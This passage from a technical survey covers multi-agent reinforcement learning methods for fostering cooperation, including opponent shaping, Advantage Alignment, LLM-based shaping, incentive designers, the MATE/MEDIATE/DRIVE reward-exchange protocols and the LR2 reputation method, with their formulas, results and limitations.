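M-FOS at first did worse than LOLA in the game of Chicken, where each player can swerve or go straight, and each loses 100 if both go straight. After a single update, LOLA usually went straight with high probability, and M-FOS, which began with a random policy, had to swerve. Once Lu and colleagues let M-FOS learn its initial policy too, it did better than LOLA, so the first encounter can matter even for a method designed for long interactions.

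Two M-FOS agents averaged −1.01 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and mostly played tit-for-tat. Because independent learning is unstable in such games, Lu and colleagues first trained each agent with naive learners, then gradually replaced these with other M-FOS agents. The choice of training partners matters a great deal. *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024) also notes that training against naive learners commonly leads to exploitation, and training against other shapers to reciprocity. The Coin Game showed the same pattern. M-FOS scored 44.26 against a PPO learner's −24.62, while two M-FOS agents scored 20.56 each and two PPO learners 4.25.

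### Advantage Alignment

*Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) also does not use the larger game. Its method changes one quantity in the ordinary policy gradient, the advantage $A_t$, which is the return an agent can expect after taking an action minus the return it expected beforehand.

The derivation starts from an assumption about the partner's behaviour, namely that the probability of each of its actions grows exponentially with the return it expects from that action. This return depends partly on how the agent will treat the partner afterwards. The agent can therefore make an action more likely by treating the partner well after it. When Duque and colleagues add this influence to agent 1's policy gradient, the update keeps its usual form, but with a modified advantage:

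$$A^*_t = A^1_t + \beta\gamma \left(\sum_{k<t} \gamma^{t-k} A^1_k\right) A^2_t$$

The first term is agent 1's own advantage, as in naive learning. The sum in brackets measures how well the episode has gone for agent 1 so far, with recent steps counting most. The last factor, $A^2_t$, measures how good the current step is for agent 2. Here $\beta$ is the weight on shaping, not a learning rate.

The added term favours actions that help agent 2 if the interaction has gone well for agent 1, and actions that hurt agent 2 if it has gone badly. For example, with $\beta = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, cooperating now might have an advantage of −0.5 for agent 1 and 1 for agent 2. If agent 1's advantage in the only previous step was 1, the modified advantage is $-0.5 + 0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.31$, so agent 1 becomes more likely to cooperate. If it was −1, the modified advantage is −1.31 and agent 1 becomes less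 likely to cooperate. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the added term produced a policy close to tit-for-tat.

Duque and colleagues prove that, under a technical assumption about how the policies are parametrised, LOLA's update contains similar products of the two agents' advantages. They also prove that the added term vanishes at any Nash equilibrium, because every action an agent plays there has an advantage of zero. This keeps a cooperative equilibrium stable, but by the same argument, the term would have no effect on two agents that already always defect.

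The method needs no partner parameters, but it needs $A^2_t$. The published algorithm gets this from a second value estimate trained on the partner's actual rewards, so agent 1 must see or be able to infer what agent 2 receives. For a bargaining game, Duque and colleagues made both agents' valuations public, because Advantage Alignment would otherwise have had information that the PPO learners it competed with lacked. They also trained in self-play, so the partners used the same algorithm.

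With more than two agents, the formula replaces $A^2_t$ with the sum of all the other agents' advantages. Each agent still keeps only one running total of how things have gone, so it doesn't have to tell the others apart, but it also can't direct its reciprocity at the agent that helped. In Cleanup, for instance, an agent that cleaned and one that only ate apples would count equally in the sum. LIO instead sets a separate incentive for each recipient.

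The largest test in that paper was Commons Harvest Open, a seven-agent relative of Harvest with six apple bushes. Each agent sees only its surroundings, as raw pixels. During training, five copies of the current agent played with two earlier versions of it. In evaluation, five copies of the trained agent played with two greedy agents that had been trained separately. On a scale where a random agent scores 0 and a strong selfish baseline scores 1, Advantage Alignment averaged 1.63, and no other method tested exceeded 0.94. The 1.63 score comes from the best of ten training runs, as the benchmark's contest rules prescribe, so a typical run may have done worse.

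The winning agents, with $\beta = 1$, guarded their own bushes, ate with moderate restraint, and zapped any agent that came near. Agents with $\beta = 2$ followed fixed routes around the bushes and left some apples on each bush. This gave the highest group return, but greedy agents could exploit it, and it did poorly in the evaluation. Defence against outsiders therefore contributed a good deal to the score of 1.63.

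Duque, Ciuca and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping*, applied Advantage Alignment to eight agents in a simulated economy. Five companies decide how much to spend on limiting climate change, and three investors repeatedly choose which companies to fund, so the links between agents can change though the population stays the same. With the simulator's original settings, selfish learners already did about as well as possible, so the researchers created a dilemma by making mitigation spending 70 times as effective. Advantage Alignment then reached higher total wealth than PPO, including versions in which investors received extra reward for backing greener companies, and did so with significantly less spending on mitigation.

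### Shaping a language model

In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) tested whether one language model can steer another's training just by playing games with it. Both agents began as gemma-2-2b-it, a small open model, and learned through PPO. Each chose its move by generating a single token, such as "C" or "D".

ShapeLLM keeps the long horizon of M-FOS but puts the shaper's memory into its prompt, which contains the last pair of moves and a running count of how often each outcome has occurred. A trial consists of five episodes of 20 rounds. The partner, an ordinary learner that sees only the last pair of moves, updates its weights after every episode. The shaper updates only at the end of the trial, to increase its total reward over all five episodes. The shaper has no access to the partner's weights or learning rule.

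Garcia Segura and colleagues used five two-player games. The table gives the average reward per round after training.

| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Shaper's partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1.00 and 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching Pennies | −0.03 and 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 and 2.00 | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag Hunt | 1.30 and 1.30 | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma with altered shaper rewards | 1.00 and 1.00 | 5.88 | 2.86 |

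In the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, the partner kept cooperating for almost no reward, although mutual defection would have given it 1. The shaper cooperated often at first, then less often but enough to keep its partner cooperating, and finally almost never. In the last game, the researchers changed the shaper's rewards so that mutual cooperation was its best outcome, and it used the same ability to teach its partner to cooperate.

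A richer prompt alone did not explain the results, because an ordinary learner given a summary of all the moves in the current episode did not become an effective shaper. The method also worked on partners that initially cooperated about 75, 50 or 25 percent of the time, with the shaper earning at least 3.95 in the Prisoner's Dilemma each time. However, Garcia Segura and colleagues trained a new shaper for each kind of partner and did not test a trained shaper on a new kind of partner. The study also covers only one small model and games with two possible moves. Its agents could not talk to each other, and communication would open up other ways to influence a partner.

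### Adapting to a partner within an episode

M-FOS and ShapeLLM both rely on a partner changing its weights. Weis and colleagues study a faster kind of learning, called in-context learning. A network with memory can change its behaviour during an episode as it sees more of its partner's moves, while its weights stay fixed. If the partner adapts this quickly, an agent can influence it and benefit in the same episode.

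Their agents played a Prisoner's Dilemma of 100 rounds. Each learning agent faced another learning agent in half of its episodes and a fixed strategy in the other half. The fixed strategy was defined by five random probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Agents received no label identifying their opponent, so they had to infer whom they were facing from the moves.

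Weis and colleagues tried two learning algorithms. One was advantage actor-critic, a standard policy gradient method. The other, Predictive Policy Improvement, trains a network to predict future moves and rewards, then uses it to simulate 15 rounds ahead and favours the moves that turn out best. Both led to cooperation between learning agents in experiments with ten random seeds.

The learning agents ended in mutual defection when the researchers removed the random strategies. They also defected when the researchers told them at the start of each episode whom they faced, by giving them either the fixed strategy's probabilities or a marker for a learning agent. According to Weis and colleagues, an agent that already knows its partner's type has no need to learn how to infer it and adapt, and adapting in this way lets other agents influence it.

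They tested the explanation in stages. An agent trained only against random strategies learned to identify each one and respond well to it within the episode. They then froze this agent and trained a second one against it. The second agent learned to extort the first, getting it to cooperate while keeping the larger share of the reward. Finally, they trained two extortionate agents against each other. Each pushed the other towards cooperation, first within episodes and then, as training updated their weights, across episodes.

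The last stage was less reliable with the actor-critic algorithm, where some pairs began to cooperate and later returned to defection. The partners' novelty was also limited. Each random strategy was new to the agent, but it had a memory of only one round and never learned. The partners that did learn used the same algorithm as the agent, and every partner stayed for 100 rounds.

### Central designers

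Central designers pay the agents from outside the game. Baumann and colleagues built a planner that brought mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma to 98.7 percent, compared with 0.004 percent without it. It also worked with ten players. When Baumann and colleagues switched the planner off and let the two-player games continue, mutual cooperation fell to 0.48 percent in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 53.8 percent in Chicken, but stayed at 99.6 percent in Stag Hunt, where it is an equilibrium without payments. Temporary incentives can therefore be enough if the agents only need help reaching a good equilibrium.

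These results relied on exact knowledge of the players' expected returns and learning steps. When the planner had to estimate them from play, mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma averaged only 61.3 percent and varied widely between runs. Baumann and colleagues also described how to fit a model of each player from its moves, but left testing the method in more complex games to future work.

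*IQ-Flow* (Guresti, Vanlioglu and Ure, 2023) describes the next method, Incentive Designer (ID, 2021), as the central counterpart of LIO. Like LIO, ID works by tracing how incentives change the agents' learning. The paper's own method, also called IQ-Flow, makes no assumptions about how the agents learn. It tries to change the rewards so that any competent self-interested learner would choose to cooperate, rather than steering the agents' updates.

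The agents play an episode under the current incentives, then update their policies by their own private rules. The designer stores a record of each episode and uses these records to estimate the long-run value of each agent's actions in two ways. The first estimate counts the whole group's extrinsic reward, and the action with the highest value is the cooperative one. The second counts only the agent's own reward, including incentives, and the action with the highest value is what a selfish agent should do. Wherever the two actions differ, the designer adjusts the incentives to make the cooperative action more valuable to the agent itself.

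The designer still uses the chain rule. With $\eta$ for the parameters of the incentive function, $\hat\theta$ for those of the selfish value estimate after its latest update, and $L$ for the remaining mismatch between the two actions, the gradient is

$$\nabla_\eta L = \left(\nabla_\eta \hat\theta\right)^T \nabla_{\hat\theta} L$$

This has the same form as LIO's gradient, except that $\hat\theta$ now belongs to the designer instead of the recipient. The designer can differentiate its own learning step without knowing anything about how other agents learn. A third value estimate, which leaves out the incentives, lets the designer recognise when an agent would cooperate anyway and avoid giving it unnecessary incentives.

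The designer must observe the game's state and every agent's actions and extrinsic reward, rather than the agents' parameters. It also needs the authority to add to everyone's reward. A company running its own platform might have this access and authority, but an ordinary participant would not.

In Escape Room with five agents, two of whom were needed at the lever, IQ-Flow reached the best possible total of 28 faster than ID. With ten agents and five needed at the lever, IQ-Flow reached the optimum of 45 but ID did not. ID's developers had reported that it could, so the difference may partly reflect the reimplementation. In two-player Cleanup, IQ-Flow matched agents that shared all their rewards. It gave the cleaner about as much incentive as ID did, but gave the harvester no unnecessary incentive.

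Performance in Cleanup became unstable late in training, when the agents' policies had drifted too far from what the designer had learned. Guresti and colleagues therefore reset the agents every 1,000 episodes but did not reset the designer. In a further test, they froze a trained incentive function and gave it to new agents, which learned much faster than agents with shared rewards and ended up with a higher return.

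### How long must the same partner stay?

The methods differ as much in this respect as in what they observe.

| Method | What it observes of others | How long the same partner must stay |
|---|---|---|
| M-FOS | Policies in matrix games, recorded play in the Coin Game | Many updates: 100 in matrix games, 16 in the Coin Game |
| ShapeLLM | Moves | Five updates per trial |
| Advantage Alignment | States, actions and rewards | Within one episode |
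| Training with a varied pool | Moves | Within one episode, of 100 rounds |
| Adaptive mechanism design and ID | Learning steps, known or estimated | Many updates |
| IQ-Flow | States, actions and rewards | No particular partner has to stay |

The entry for Advantage Alignment follows from its formula, which sums past advantages only within the current episode. In the experiments, though, the agent trained only with current or earlier versions of itself. An unfamiliar partner with different rewards would make the learned value estimates wrong, and the agent might need many episodes to correct them.

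The entry for IQ-Flow is based on the resets and the frozen incentive function. In both cases, every learner was replaced at once, which is a drastic form of partner turnover. But the new learners had the same abilities, used the same algorithm and played the same two-player game as the ones they replaced. They also stayed long enough to learn what the incentives rewarded.

A method that works without a partner model may still need a lasting partner. M-FOS requires no model of how its partner learns, yet of all these methods it depends most obviously on a long relationship, because the shaper collects its reward only after the partner has changed. IQ-Flow avoids this dependence largely because of its objective. Its designer counts everyone's reward, so it succeeds whenever a recipient cooperates, no matter who benefits. A self-interested agent offering incentives could use IQ-Flow's value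 estimates instead of the recipient's parameters, but it would still need the recipient to stay.

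## Fixed rules for exchanging rewards with whoever is nearby

An agent that may not meet a recipient again could follow a fixed rule for exchanging rewards instead of learning how to reward that recipient. Some methods of peer incentivisation, in which agents reward or penalise one another directly, give every agent the same rule to apply at each step to whichever agents are nearby. The three methods below, MATE, MEDIATE and DRIVE, come from overlapping teams based largely at LMU Munich. They work without an incentive function or a prediction of how a neighbour will learn, but they require agents to follow the rule, and a self-interested agent may have good reason not to.

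### Gifts to whoever is in range

Lupu and Precup took an early step towards fixed rules with their gifting beam, which rewarded any agent in range. They deliberately made the agents indistinguishable, because learning a separate gifting policy for each of the others becomes intractable in a large group. Each agent still had to learn when to give.

Lupu and Precup think that gifts deducted from the giver's own reward helped in Harvest partly through a side effect. While exploring at random, agents sometimes fired the gifting beam and lost reward if another agent was in range. They could prevent these losses by removing nearby agents with the other beam, which gave them an early reason to learn to aim it. The gifts may also have encouraged some restraint. When Lupu and Precup disabled both beams and tested saved copies of the agents, those trained with these gifts harvested more sustainably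 than the rest between episodes 1,500 and 3,000.

By the end of training, however, the agents had almost stopped giving, because each did better by accepting gifts and making none. This fits Wang and colleagues' proof for one-shot games, which also implies that mutual defection remains the equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma when gifts are voluntary. MATE and its successors avoid this result by building the exchange into each agent's reward, so agents cannot opt out.

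### MATE: a token and an answer

*Emergent cooperation from mutual acknowledgment exchange in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Phan, Sommer and colleagues, 2024) describes Mutual Acknowledgment Token Exchange (MATE), in which agents exchange messages in two rounds after every step of the game.

In the first round, each agent checks whether its situation has improved by calculating

$$r^i_t + \gamma V^i(o^i_{t+1}) - V^i(o^i_t)$$

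Here $V^i(o)$ is the return that agent $i$ has learned to expect after observation $o$. The result is positive if the step went better than expected, counting both the immediate reward and the return the agent now expects. If the result is zero or more, the agent sends every neighbour a token, which is a fixed reward $x$.

In the second round, each neighbour adds the token to its own reward and makes the same check. If the result is zero or more, it accepts the token and sends $x$ back. If the token does not make up for what it has lost, it rejects the token and sends back $-x$. Each agent then learns from the reward

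$$\hat r^i_t = r^i_t + \max_j x_j + \min_j y_j$$

where $x_j$ are the tokens it received and $y_j$ are the answers to its own token. Because of the maximum, an agent gains at most one token from requests, however many arrive. Because of the minimum, a single rejection counts for more than any number of acceptances, so satisfied neighbours cannot outvote the one that an agent has harmed. As in LIO, nobody pays for these rewards, but the formula limits the extra reward to two tokens per agent at each step.

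Suppose one agent defects in the Prisoner's Dilemma and the other cooperates. The defector has done well and sends a token. The cooperator keeps it but rejects it, because it does not make up for the loss, so the defector loses $x$. If both cooperate, each gains one token from the other's request and one from the other's answer. The payoffs become:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
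| **Cooperate** | −1 + 2x, −1 + 2x | −3 + x, 0 − x |
| **Defect** | 0 − x, −3 + x | −2, −2 |

Altmann and colleagues use this table to work out how large the token must be. Against a cooperator, cooperating pays at least as well as defecting if $-1 + 2x \geq -x$, so $x$ must be at least 1/3. Against a defector, the condition is $-3 + x \geq -2$, so $x$ must be at least 1. In general, write $T$ for the payoff from defecting against a cooperator, $R$ for mutual cooperation, $P$ for mutual defection and $S$ for cooperating with a defector. The token must then satisfy

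$$x \geq \max\left\{P - S,\ \frac{T - R}{3}\right\}$$

When a token is worth exactly 1, cooperating with a defector gives the same reward as defecting, so mutual defection is still an equilibrium. A slightly larger token removes that equilibrium. The table also simplifies learning by assuming that agents send tokens after mutual cooperation but not after mutual defection. A real agent sends one whenever it does at least as well as it has come to expect.

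Phan and colleagues also tried a simpler check for improvement, in which each agent compared its latest reward with its average so far. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, agents using this check ended up in mutual defection, while those that took future prospects into account cooperated.

The token's size also mattered. In the four-agent Coin Game, Phan and colleagues tried tokens of 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2 and 4, and 1 clearly worked best. With smaller tokens, the agents took one another's coins more often. With larger ones, a single agent often bribed the other three to keep away while it collected the coins. In Harvest with twelve agents, tokens from 0.5 to 2 worked well. At 4, agents with a neighbour in view could earn more by standing about and exchanging tokens than by picking apples, and only those with nobody nearby still harvested greedily.

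### MEDIATE: agreeing on the size of the token

A designer who does not know the rewards in advance cannot calculate the right token value. *MEDIATE* (Altmann, Winter and colleagues, 2024) therefore lets the agents set it themselves. The paper first tests the effect of unequal tokens in the two-agent Coin Game. Cooperation was highest when both agents used 1 or both used 2, lower when one used 1 and the other used 2, and lower still as the gap widened. So the tokens have to be equal as well as large enough.

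Under MEDIATE, each agent starts with a token of 0.1 and adjusts it after every epoch, a batch of ten episodes:

$$x^i \leftarrow \max\left(x^i + 0.1\,\frac{V^i_{\text{new}} - V^i_{\text{old}}}{V^i_{\text{old}}}\,\left|r^i_{\min}\right|,\ 0\right)$$

$V^i_{\text{new}}$ and $V^i_{\text{old}}$ summarise the agent's value estimates in the latest and previous epochs, and $r^i_{\min}$ is the lowest reward it has received. For example, if its estimates rise by 10 percent and its lowest reward is −2, its token grows by 0.02. The last factor ties the token to the scale of the game's rewards.

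The agents then average their tokens without revealing them. Each agent splits its token into random parts that add up to the token's value, keeps one part and sends each neighbour another. Every agent then announces the sum of the parts it holds. These sums add up to the total of all the tokens, which is divided by the number of agents to get the average. In one variant, each agent next adjusts this average, and in another it adjusts its own earlier token. Neither variant was better in every game.

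Agreeing on a token helped most in larger groups. In the Coin Game with six agents, 18 percent of the coins that agents collected were their own colour when they set their tokens without any agreement. This rose to 41 percent when they adjusted their own tokens before averaging, and to 50 percent when they adjusted the shared average. MATE with its usual token of 1 reached 39 percent, so most of the benefit here came from having equal tokens. The results for MEDIATE also varied a good deal between runs. Its advantage over MATE was clearer in a two-agent version with much smaller rewards, where a token of 1 was far too large and MEDIATE reached 93 to 97 percent, compared with 69 percent for MATE.

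Reaching agreement makes MEDIATE less local than MATE. When agents move around and not all of them are neighbours, they must forward one another's sums over several steps until everyone has them. They also need to know how many agents there are, which is difficult when agents can join or leave.

### DRIVE: exchanging reward differences

In January 2026, Altmann and colleagues replaced the token with something the agents can calculate directly from their rewards. In Dynamic Reward Incentives for Variable Exchange (DRIVE), each agent keeps a running average $\bar r_i$ of its rewards in the current epoch. After a step, it makes the same check as in MATE. If it has done at least as well as expected, it sends its latest reward $r_i$ to all its neighbours as a request. Each neighbour $j$ replies with the difference between its own average and that reward:

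$$\Delta_{ij} = \bar r_j - r_i$$

A negative reply means that the neighbour has been doing worse on average than the requesting agent has just done. The agent then learns from the shaped reward

$$\hat r_i = r_i - \min_j \Delta_{ji} + \min_j \Delta_{ij}$$

The last term is the lowest reply to the agent's own request, which usually comes from its worst-off neighbour. The middle term uses the lowest of the differences that the agent calculated when others sent it requests. If another agent is doing much better, this difference is negative, and subtracting it raises the agent's reward. The last term is zero if the agent sent no requests, and the middle term is zero if it received none.

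Take the Prisoner's Dilemma again. Agent 1 defects and gets 0, while agent 2 cooperates and gets −3. Agent 1 has done well, so it sends a request of 0, but agent 2 sends none. If agent 1 has been exploiting it for the whole epoch, agent 2's average is also −3 and its reply is $-3 - 0 = -3$. Agent 1's shaped reward is $0 + (-3) = -3$, and agent 2's is $-3 - (-3) = 0$. The exploiter and its victim have swapped payoffs. When both agents do the same thing throughout, the differences are zero and nothing changes. The full table is:

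| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | −1, −1 | 0, −3 |
| **Defect** | −3, 0 | −2, −2 |

Cooperating now earns 2 more than defecting, whatever the other agent does, so mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium. The same holds for any Prisoner's Dilemma, because $R > S$ and $T > P$ by definition. Altmann and colleagues note that this proof about incentives does not guarantee that learning agents will converge to cooperation.

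The full swap also depends on the victim's average being as low as −3. When an agent sends a request and receives none, its own reward cancels out of the formula, so its shaped reward equals the lowest average among its neighbours. Suppose agent 2 has cooperated with cooperative partners all epoch and has an average of about −1. If agent 1 exploits it once, agent 1's shaped reward is also about −1, roughly what it would have got by cooperating. The penalty grows only as the victim's average falls. Altmann and colleagues chose the average so that one unlucky step would not trigger a large transfer. But by the same formula, an agent that exploited a different partner with a high average each time would do about as well as by cooperating, though they did not test this case.

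DRIVE also treats any large difference in reward as a sign of exploitation. In two-agent Escape Room, if the agent at the lever averages −1, it replies to the other agent's reward of 10 with −11. The agent that leaves then gets −1 and the agent at the lever gets 10, so leaving becomes unattractive even though one of them has to leave. LIO was built for this kind of division of labour, but Altmann and colleagues tested DRIVE in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Coin Game and Harvest, where all agents cooperate in the same way.

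### Why rescaling leaves DRIVE intact

DRIVE was mainly meant to cope with rewards that change during training, for example because a sensor wears out or demand for a resource grows. Suppose every reward $r$ in an epoch becomes $cr + b$, where $c > 0$ and both constants are the same for all agents. The constant $b$ cancels out of each difference, so $\Delta_{ij}$ becomes $c\Delta_{ij}$ and the shaped reward becomes $c\hat r_i + b$, which leaves the ranking of the payoffs unchanged.

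A fixed token does not adjust in this way. If all payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma are ten times as large, MATE needs a token of at least 10. With a token of 1, an agent that cooperates with a defector gets −29 but would get −20 by defecting. Under DRIVE, every entry in the table becomes ten times as large, so cooperating still gives a higher reward.

The size of the rewards can also affect how fast an agent learns. To remove this effect, Altmann and colleagues have each agent subtract the mean from its returns in an epoch and divide the result by the returns' standard deviation. Rescaling the rewards then leaves the learning updates unchanged. In one test, the reward scale repeatedly fell close to zero, which made all outcomes look almost the same. Cooperation dipped each time but recovered.

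The proof requires every agent's rewards to change in the same way. If only one agent's rewards doubled, its neighbours' replies would look like evidence of exploitation. Phan and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit for MATE, which assumes that all agents value an apple or a coin equally.

### What happens when the neighbours change

These rules suit changing neighbourhoods because they use only the neighbours present at that step. MATE and DRIVE take a maximum or minimum over whatever messages arrive, which works for two neighbours or ten. In LIO, by contrast, adding an agent changes the shape of the incentive function's network. MATE also doesn't store who the neighbours were or whom it has penalised, so an agent can respond well to a newcomer at once, and equally well to one that has just harmed it.

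In Harvest, neighbours changed as agents moved, but the population stayed the same. Both methods cooperated at least as well as LIO, which could communicate with every agent, and MATE tolerated a fair number of lost messages. An agent's value estimate reflects the neighbours it has had so far, so if a very different group replaced them, the agent would misjudge whether it was doing well until it had learned what to expect.

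Altmann and colleagues prove that cooperation remains the best choice when many agents play Prisoner's Dilemmas with their neighbours on a fixed graph. But they prove this for DRIVE applied to each pair separately, whereas the algorithm itself takes minimums over all neighbours. For partners that change at random, they give an argument but no proof. A victim can penalise the agent that exploited it if the two can exchange messages. Otherwise, the penalty must come from another neighbour whose rewards fall because of the same behaviour. Such a neighbour probably exists in Harvest, where an agent that strips a patch harms everyone nearby, but there may be none after a private exchange with a partner that has since left.

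### Agents that break the rules

Phan and colleagues tested MATE with one agent that deviated from the protocol. In separate experiments, this agent took no part in the exchange, sent no tokens (and so received no rejections), or sent tokens but ignored the answers. With four agents in the Coin Game, all three kinds of deviation reduced cooperation, and complete non-participation reduced it most, but the groups still cooperated more than ordinary learners. With twelve agents in Harvest, the deviating agent made no noticeable difference. Phan and colleagues attribute this to local communication, but one agent in twelve is also a much smaller share of the group than one in four. They measured outcomes for the whole group, so we can't tell from their results whether the deviating agent itself gained.

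For DRIVE, the evidence is an analysis, not an experiment. Altmann and colleagues work out what two agents would get if one defects, the other cooperates, and one or both break the protocol. With the payoffs used here, the results are:

| | Defector | Cooperator |
|---|---|---|
| Both follow the protocol | −3 | 0 |
| Defector sends no request | 0 | −3 |
| Cooperator sends no reply | 0 | −3 |
| One of them sends false messages | Unpredictable | Unpredictable |
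| Neither takes part | 0 | −3 |

The second row of Altmann and colleagues' table is the most troubling. An agent that defects and withholds requests keeps its 0, while cooperating would have got it only −1, so it has an incentive to defect silently. This counts against their argument that an agent which withholds requests gives up the benefits of the exchange and gains no stable advantage.

In a larger group, if one neighbour fails to reply, another can still impose a penalty, though perhaps a smaller one. Because DRIVE uses the lowest reply, the penalty does not shrink as the group grows. Altmann and colleagues show that every defector that sends requests still faces a penalty if it has harmed at least one honest neighbour. In a group where everyone can communicate, a single honest neighbour may be enough. But the penalty applies only to defectors that report their own gains, and Altmann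 and colleagues accept that no scheme based on self-reports can punish an agent that always defects and never sends a request.

False replies are a different problem, because the agent counts only the lowest reply. Suppose an agent has cooperated, received −1, and sent a request. If one neighbour falsely replies with −20, the agent's shaped reward drops to −21, whatever its honest neighbours reply. Altmann and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. They also expect little harm from requests sent by agents that have not done well, but they do not consider requests that exaggerate the sender's reward. By the formula, a false request of 50 would add roughly 50 to each neighbour's reward, whatever that neighbour had done. Nikkhoo and colleagues used a similar attack to stop LIO recipients from learning.

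### Why would a self-interested agent adopt the rule?

An agent that uses DRIVE calculates its own shaped reward and trains on it, so the exploiter in the Prisoner's Dilemma must itself subtract 3 from its reward. A designer who controls all the agents can make sure that they do this. If the agents have different owners, an owner who cares only about extrinsic reward would do better to let their agent ignore the penalty. The proof that cooperation is the best choice applies only if the agent has already accepted the shaped rewards. Altmann and colleagues describe this approach as ordinary reward design. In that sense, the cooperation comes from the designer, not from agents discovering that it serves their own interests.

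Evolutionary models raise a related difficulty. In *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions* (2026), some players in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma cooperate and also give up some of their own payoff to reward or punish others. This puts them at a disadvantage against players who only cooperate. MATE and DRIVE largely avoid this problem because sending a token or a reply doesn't reduce the sender's payoff. Agents must still give up the gains from defecting, which is the sacrifice that makes the game a dilemma.

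An agent might accept that sacrifice if others could recognise when it cheated and treat it accordingly. Altmann and colleagues suggest giving agents identities so that their neighbours can respond to each one individually. Lupu and Precup had earlier rejected identities for large groups because agents would have too much to learn, and they left open how to detect cheats without identities.

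## Reputation in place of a model of each partner

Under MATE and DRIVE, neighbours can penalise an agent only while they can exchange messages with it. A reputation is a score that summarises how others have judged an agent's past conduct. It lasts after contact ends, so a partner that has never met the agent could look it up instead of watching the agent for many rounds or fitting a model to its behaviour.

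Reputation might also give agents a reason to help partners they will not meet again. In indirect reciprocity, a helper can be repaid by agents it has never helped, because they have seen or heard that it deserves help. Agents need a norm, which is a rule for scoring conduct, and they must treat one another according to the scores. They have reason to earn a good score only if others act on it, and others have reason to do so only if scores predict behaviour. *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning* (2021) concluded that learning agents face two coordination problems, because they must learn to act on reputations and also agree on how to assign them.

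Newer methods often fix the norm in advance or reward agents directly for having a good reputation. The more a method builds in this way, the less its results show about whether reputation can replace a model of each partner.

### LR2: scaling an agent's reward by its reputation

*Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* introduced Learning with Reputation Reward (LR2) in February 2025. In the main experiments, 400 agents sit on a fixed lattice and each plays the Prisoner's Dilemma with its four neighbours, using the same move against all of them. The payoff is 1 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection. The payoffs for exploiting a cooperator ($T$) and for being exploited ($S$) vary between experiments.

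Each agent learns two policies. The dilemma policy decides whether to cooperate, based on the agent's own reputation and those of its neighbours. The evaluation policy takes in the neighbours' moves and reputations and gives each neighbour a score between 0 and 1. An agent's reputation $P^i_t$ is a running average of the scores it receives, and it scales the agent's extrinsic reward:

$$r^i_t = \left[\beta + (1-\beta)P^i_t\right] r^{i,\text{env}}_t$$

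The constant $\beta$ is the share of the reward that an agent keeps regardless of its reputation. With $\beta = 0.5$, an agent with a reputation of 1 learns from its full reward, and an agent with a reputation of 0 learns from half of it.

When $T = 1.3$ and $S = -0.3$, an agent whose four neighbours all cooperate gets 4 for cooperating and 5.2 for defecting. With $\beta = 0.5$, the 5.2 counts as only 2.6 once the agent's reputation has fallen to 0. If $k$ neighbours cooperate, a cooperator with a perfect reputation gets $1.3k - 1.2$ and a defector with the worst reputation gets $1.3k\beta$. Cooperating is then better if at least two neighbours cooperate when $\beta = 0.5$. At least three must cooperate when $\beta = 0.6$, and all four when $\beta = 0.7$. The experiments fit this calculation well. At $T = 1.3$, agents cooperated 98 percent of the time with $\beta = 0.5$, 82 percent with 0.6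 and 15 percent with 0.7.

The scaling works against an agent whose neighbours all defect. It loses 1.2 by cooperating if its reputation is perfect, but only 0.6 if its reputation is 0. Song, Huang and colleagues (2026) criticise LR2 in *Learning to Cooperate with Emergent Reputation via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* because a better reputation increases the loss from cooperating with a defector. LR2 can therefore protect cooperation that already exists, but it doesn't help a lone cooperator. During training, cooperation first declined but survived in clusters, then spread from them once agents had learned to give defectors low scores.

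### An update that still needs the neighbours' policies

LR2 trains its evaluation policy much as LIO trains its incentive function, with scores in place of payments. If $\eta^i$ are the parameters of agent $i$'s evaluation policy and $\hat\theta^j$ those of neighbour $j$'s updated dilemma policy, the update is

$$\sum_{j}\sum_{t} \nabla_{\eta^i} \log \pi_{\hat\theta^j}(\hat a^j_t \mid \hat o^j_t)\, G'^i_t$$

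where $G'^i_t$ is the return that the scoring should increase. As in LIO, the gradient passes through the neighbour's learning step. LR2's developers describe the method as working from local observations. That is true of how the agents act, but in training they need each neighbour's policy or a model of it.

There is also a problem with the reward inside $G'^i_t$. Agents are supposed to compare what they earn from each neighbour with what they earn from the average neighbour. If $r^{i,j}$ is agent $i$'s reward from its game with $j$, $r^i$ is its total over all games, and $n$ is the number of neighbours, the printed formula is

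$$\sum_{j}\left(r^{i,j} - \frac{r^i}{n}\right)$$

This sum is always zero. Suppose a cooperating agent has three neighbours that cooperate and one that defects. It earns 1, 1, 1 and −0.3, which averages 0.675. The differences from this average are 0.325 three times and −0.975 once, which add up to zero. The objective would then contain only a penalty for disagreeing with other agents' scores.

The preprint and the conference version of *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* both print the formula this way. The experiments may have kept the differences separate and matched each one to the gradient for that neighbour, which would fit the verbal description. The released code should show what the experiments computed.

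### What LR2 achieved

The table compares LR2 with two simpler kinds of agent by the average share of cooperative moves after training, over five runs. One saw its neighbours' past moves but had no reputations. The other learned to assign reputations and could see them, but its reward did not depend on them.

| Agents | $T = 1.1$, $S = -0.1$ | $T = 1.3$, $S = -0.3$ |
|---|---|---|
| Past moves only | 0.00 | 0.00 |
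| Reputation as information only | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| LR2 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

Seeing reputations was almost enough for agents to cooperate in the milder dilemma, but in the harsher one they cooperated only if reputation also changed their reward. This bears on whether a score can replace a partner model, because a score used that way gives agents information without changing their reward.

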